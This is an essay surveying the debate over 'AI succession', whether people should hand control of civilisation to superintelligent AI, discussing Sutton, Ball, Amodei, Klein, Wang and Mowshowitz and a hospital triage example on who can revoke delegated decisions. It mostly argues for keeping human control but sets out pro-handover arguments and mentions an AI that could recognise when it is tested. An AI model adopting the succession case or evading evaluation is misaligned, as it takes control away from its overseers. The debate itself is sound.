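Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described intelligent machines in *Mind Children* (1988) as humanity's descendants. Like other children, they would learn from their parents, then go their own way and outlive them. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, gave a talk in 2023 called "AI Succession", in which he urged people to prepare for this future and not resist it. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025 he gave his reasoning in four steps:

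1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity and decides how the world should run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AI, or people enhanced by AI, will inevitably succeed today's humans, but that people can choose whether to see these successors as offspring to be proud of. He gives no date, so his argument has the same weakness as other predictions about the distant future. The argument is also only about what will happen, so people who want to welcome succession still have to show that it would be good.

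The best argument that handing over control would be good is based on fairness between minds. Few people regret that their ape-like ancestors gave way to humans. If machines could know more, feel more deeply and treat one another better than people do, a future full of them might be better than one full of us, and preferring humans would look like prejudice. *AI 161 Part 2: Every Debate on AI* quotes Michael Druggan, who thinks superintelligence is valuable enough to justify a risk of human extinction, though he would like people and machines to live together in peace. When somebody replied that they would prefer their child to live, he called this selfish. Teslo also cites an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis, which calls humans a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer before the main software takes over. Elon Musk has used the same word. According to Teslo, Musk first became interested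 in AI because he opposed the successionism of Larry Page, a co-founder of Google.

Nobody knows whether machines can feel anything. If they cannot, a universe populated only by machines would contain nobody to enjoy it. The comparison with children also fails. Parents do not usually have to die so that their children can live. They also choose parenthood for themselves, while the builders of an artificial heir would be choosing for eight billion other people. Even someone who accepts the argument has little reason to hurry, since heirs built in three hundred years would be just as worthy.

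### What gives people the right to rule?

Dean Ball opposes handing over control on principle. In a talk at Harvard, quoted by The Harvard Crimson, he said he despised the silent consensus and rejected "the forfeiture of human primacy". He wants people to use AI to ask bolder questions about the world and so become "a man expanded". But he conceded that if AI-run companies began to beat human competitors, people might have to abandon many basic principles of liberalism.

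The Harvard Salient reports that Ball thinks people are entitled to go on directing civilisation because they built it. In Ball's view, AI systems may join the conversation, but it remains a human one. Ball calls this attitude "human chauvinism".

The Salient agrees that people should stay in charge but argues that Ball has failed to show why. It says he values human activity merely because humans do it, and leaves out virtue, the capacity to choose well. It argues that AI should make people better as well as more knowledgeable. It also suggests that an OpenAI executive can't risk saying that some uses of AI are bad for the people who pay for them.

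Ball's appeal to history needs support, since a family has no right to govern a town just because its ancestors founded it. But basing the right to rule on virtue instead is risky, because a machine more virtuous than people would then have a better claim than they do. Ball's position avoids this problem because it does not require people to be better than machines at anything.

Dario Amodei gives a firmer reason in a statement of November 25, which Mowshowitz quotes at length. He writes that advocates of autocracy have claimed since ancient Greece and Rome that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but says that even if it were true, people should not trade legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He applies the same argument to government by AI. This directly answers Alexander's robot legislators, because it would hold even if they legislated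 well.

Legitimacy also depends on consent. Teslo asks how most of humanity would ever have consented to rule by AI, and Zhou writes, "I do not consent." A worldwide referendum could in principle obtain consent, but only from people alive at the time. Their grandchildren would live under the same rulers and could not vote them out.

### The red button

In *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, a Bulgarian translation of his *New York Times* essay, the columnist Ezra Klein offers Americans an imaginary bargain. If they press a red button, China becomes far more powerful than any other country, and Americans can barely follow what its scientists and companies are doing. In return, Americans get new medicines, cheap energy and more wealth than ever, and may not need to work. They can never reverse the decision. Klein says that people who promise an AI utopia imagine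 a more extreme version of this world, with AI in China's place. The trade-off between control and wealth therefore arises even if AI turns out as its makers hope.

Many readers would refuse to press the button, but some of their reasons may not apply to AI. The Chinese government has interests of its own, which an aligned AI might not have. Some people would also refuse out of national pride.

The bargain combines two losses that can occur separately, losing the lead and losing self-government. Danes already live in a world that larger countries lead, and few of them can follow the latest research in physics, but they elect the parliament that governs Denmark. More people might press the button if Americans would lose only their lead and not their Congress as well.

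Klein's condition that the choice is permanent matters more. Suppose life under human control is worth 60 points, life under a benevolent AI is worth 100, and life under a bad one is worth 0. Someone who is 70 percent sure that an AI is benevolent would expect 70 points from handing over control now, which is better than 60. But if ten years of research would reveal which kind it was, people could then accept a good AI and refuse a bad one. Waiting would be worth 88 points on average, so they should wait unless the delay would lose them more than 18 points.

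The numbers are invented, and many people whom a good AI would have saved could die during the ten-year delay. Waiting helps only if researchers can learn to tell a good AI from a bad one, which would be hard if a bad AI could recognise when it was being tested.

Under this bargain, people might also lose their sense of purpose. Fakti.bg's *Artificial Intelligence Could Make Us Richer* recounts a conversation from Klein's essay between the comedian Jon Stewart and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September. Coxon said he believed in the utopia that AI's makers promise, then said he expected there to be no jobs at all. Klein doubts that people would run out of things to do. People still play chess nearly thirty years after a computer beat the world champion.

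Paid work differs from chess because it also makes people useful to one another, and Teslo has found hardly any satisfying account of how they would stay useful. Zhou describes a smaller loss that has already begun. A friend of his who had never played Pokémon Blue for speed set a new software-assisted speed record for the game by prompting Claude for a couple of days. These losses are good reasons to limit some kinds of automation, but they do not settle who should govern, because people could lose either their jobs or their vote without losing the other.

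### The dispute over Anthropic

The argument became a public quarrel between companies on November 25, when Axios published Mills's article about a view it called common inside Anthropic. Unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions told Mills that some employees had reached a consensus that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued in public for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

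Mills also listed earlier remarks by Amodei:

- **Safety.** He told the *New York Times* in February 2026 that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, though society would need time to adapt.
- **Defence.** He told CBS that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if its adversaries deployed them first.
- **Research.** In November 2024 he said that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to people.
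- **The economy.** In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" he described one possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in people. He added that their judgement could derive from human values.

Amodei has also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. The most striking evidence against Anthropic is an old internal slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that contains the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that it received full corporate approval. The phrase appears in brackets in a question about the company's vision for a better world, so it is hard to tell how seriously its author meant it.

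Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reported that he opposes letting AI govern but has mixed views about letting it automate tasks such as driving cars, designing cancer drugs or writing software from start to finish, because this could save many lives but could also displace workers too quickly. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios said it stood by its reporting, according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

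The article and the denial contradict each other less than they seem to. Mills's sources described what some employees thought, while Amodei described his own view. Her headline referred to "free will", but the article began with the weaker claim that people should surrender "some decision-making power". Amodei already accepts doing so for particular tasks. Readers can't judge the unnamed sources without knowing how many there were or whether any worked for a competitor.

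On Mills's list, the remark about the economy comes closest to government by AI, because deciding who gets what is a political question. Amodei presented it as one possibility. The rite of passage he called "inevitable" in *The Adolescence of Technology* was a test of whether people could handle enormous power, not a transfer of that power to machines.

Critics disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial that he supports a handover. Williams does not, and thinks it reasonable to infer support from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz, who is sceptical of every AI company's plans, says that as far as he knows the denial matches Amodei's other public statements. The public record supports Amodei's account of the position he has taken, though it can't show what he privately expects. His rivals have taken much the same position. Castro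 reports that Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" that month.

### Who can take a decision back?

Amodei's distinction between tasks and government is harder to apply when one decision involves both, as in medical triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. Suppose an intensive care unit has one free bed and two patients who need it. The bed would raise a 75-year-old man's chance of survival from 20 to 70 percent, and if he survived he would probably live another 10 years. It would raise a 30-year-old woman's chance from 60 to 90 percent, and if she survived she would probably live another 50.

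If the aim is to save the most lives, the man should get the bed, because it raises his chance of survival by 50 percentage points and hers by only 30. If the aim is to save the most years of life, the woman should get it, because the expected gain is 15 years for her and 5 for him. An AI might do the task of estimating these numbers better than any doctor, but better estimates would not show which aim is right. Choosing the aim is a small act of government, and a hospital that bought a triage system without asking which aim its developers had chosen would hand over that choice without noticing.

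Whether people keep control also depends on who can revoke the arrangement:

| How the hospital uses AI | Who can take the decision back |
|---|---|
| AI ranks patients and a nurse decides | The nurse, immediately |
| AI decides, using an aim that the hospital's board chose | The board, if the staff can still do triage |
| AI decides and also adjusts the aim | The board, if it notices the change |
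| AI does all triage and nobody else knows how | Nobody, in practice |

The AI in the last row only sorts patients, so going by Amodei's examples, it would count as an automated task. But people could not overrule it or do without it, which for them would be much like being governed. To take back a task they have delegated, people need the legal power to do so, enough understanding to see that something has gone wrong, and someone else who can do the work. A hospital could preserve the skill by having nurses sort patients without the AI one day a month, but patients would still depend on the board to act for them.

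The same test helps with the other cases. A city that lets driverless taxis onto its streets can withdraw their permits. Alexander's robot legislators would leave people in control if voters could dismiss them at the next election and had capable human candidates to replace them. But a superintelligence that could persuade voters of almost anything might make the power to dismiss it worthless. An AI with permission to arrange the world as it saw fit would not need to persuade anyone, because people would already have given up that power.

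### Rejecting inevitability as well

Alexandr Wang of Meta opposes handing over control and rejects the belief that this is inevitable. In an essay posted on X on November 22, which TheWrap quotes, he wrote that superintelligence "is arriving". He found it hard to imagine people controlling unlimited recursive self-improvement, or a superintelligence a thousand times as capable as they are in every field. But he called it lazy to conclude that such machines are inevitable and that all that remains is to make them safe. He wants the whole industry to leave its "default path" and build technology that gives people more agency.

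Wang's claims that superintelligence is arriving and that it is not inevitable can both be true if he thinks that machines somewhat better than people are close, but that people can still choose whether to build machines a thousand times better. His position would then be close to OpenAI's proposal to limit how far machines get ahead of people.

As evidence of Meta's good faith, Wang says that it delayed its Muse model for months and that Mark Zuckerberg has called on all AI companies to devote the vast majority of their computing power to serving people and customers instead of recursive self-improvement. The delay was a real sacrifice, but Zuckerberg's proposal would restrain companies less than it seems to. A company that doubled its computing power every year could devote only a tenth of it to self-improvement, and the computing power it used for self-improvement would still double every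 year.

### Is there another plan?

Mowshowitz opposes handover but argues that its other opponents have no stable alternative. He says every plan he knows of, except not building superintelligence at all, would either fall apart or lead to something worse. He thinks most leaders of AI companies know that people do not want handover. He sums up their approach as "The Plan is No Plan", saying that they talk vaguely about democracy and hope people will work something out later with help from wiser machines.

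His objection is strong because companies that keep people in charge can lose out to competitors, so a plan that depends on each company's good intentions will probably fail. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" and who similarly says that it is easy to oppose handover in principle, but that organisations end up giving more of themselves to AI whatever their original goals were.

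Jan Leike, who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, has disavowed the silent consensus. This suggests that not everyone at Anthropic supports it, but his disavowal does not provide a plan. Boaz Barak's plan to have AI monitor AI still lacks a way to cap the rate of progress. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, wants companies to report to the government how much of their AI development they have automated. Such reports could warn the government that people were losing control, but the government would still need the power to intervene.

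Paul Christiano comes closer to answering the objection. He puts the chance of disaster at 50 percent if developers go as fast as they can, according to Mowshowitz, and wants them to pause progress on frontier algorithms until their security and alignment are ready. This would delay superintelligence without ruling it out permanently.

Mowshowitz is right that nobody has described an arrangement that would reliably keep people in control of superintelligence for good. But his own option is not stable either, since every country able to build such a machine would have to keep holding back. People could survive its failure, though. If a ban broke down after twenty years, they would face the same choice again with twenty more years of research, but they would have gone without whatever a benevolent AI could have done for them in that time.
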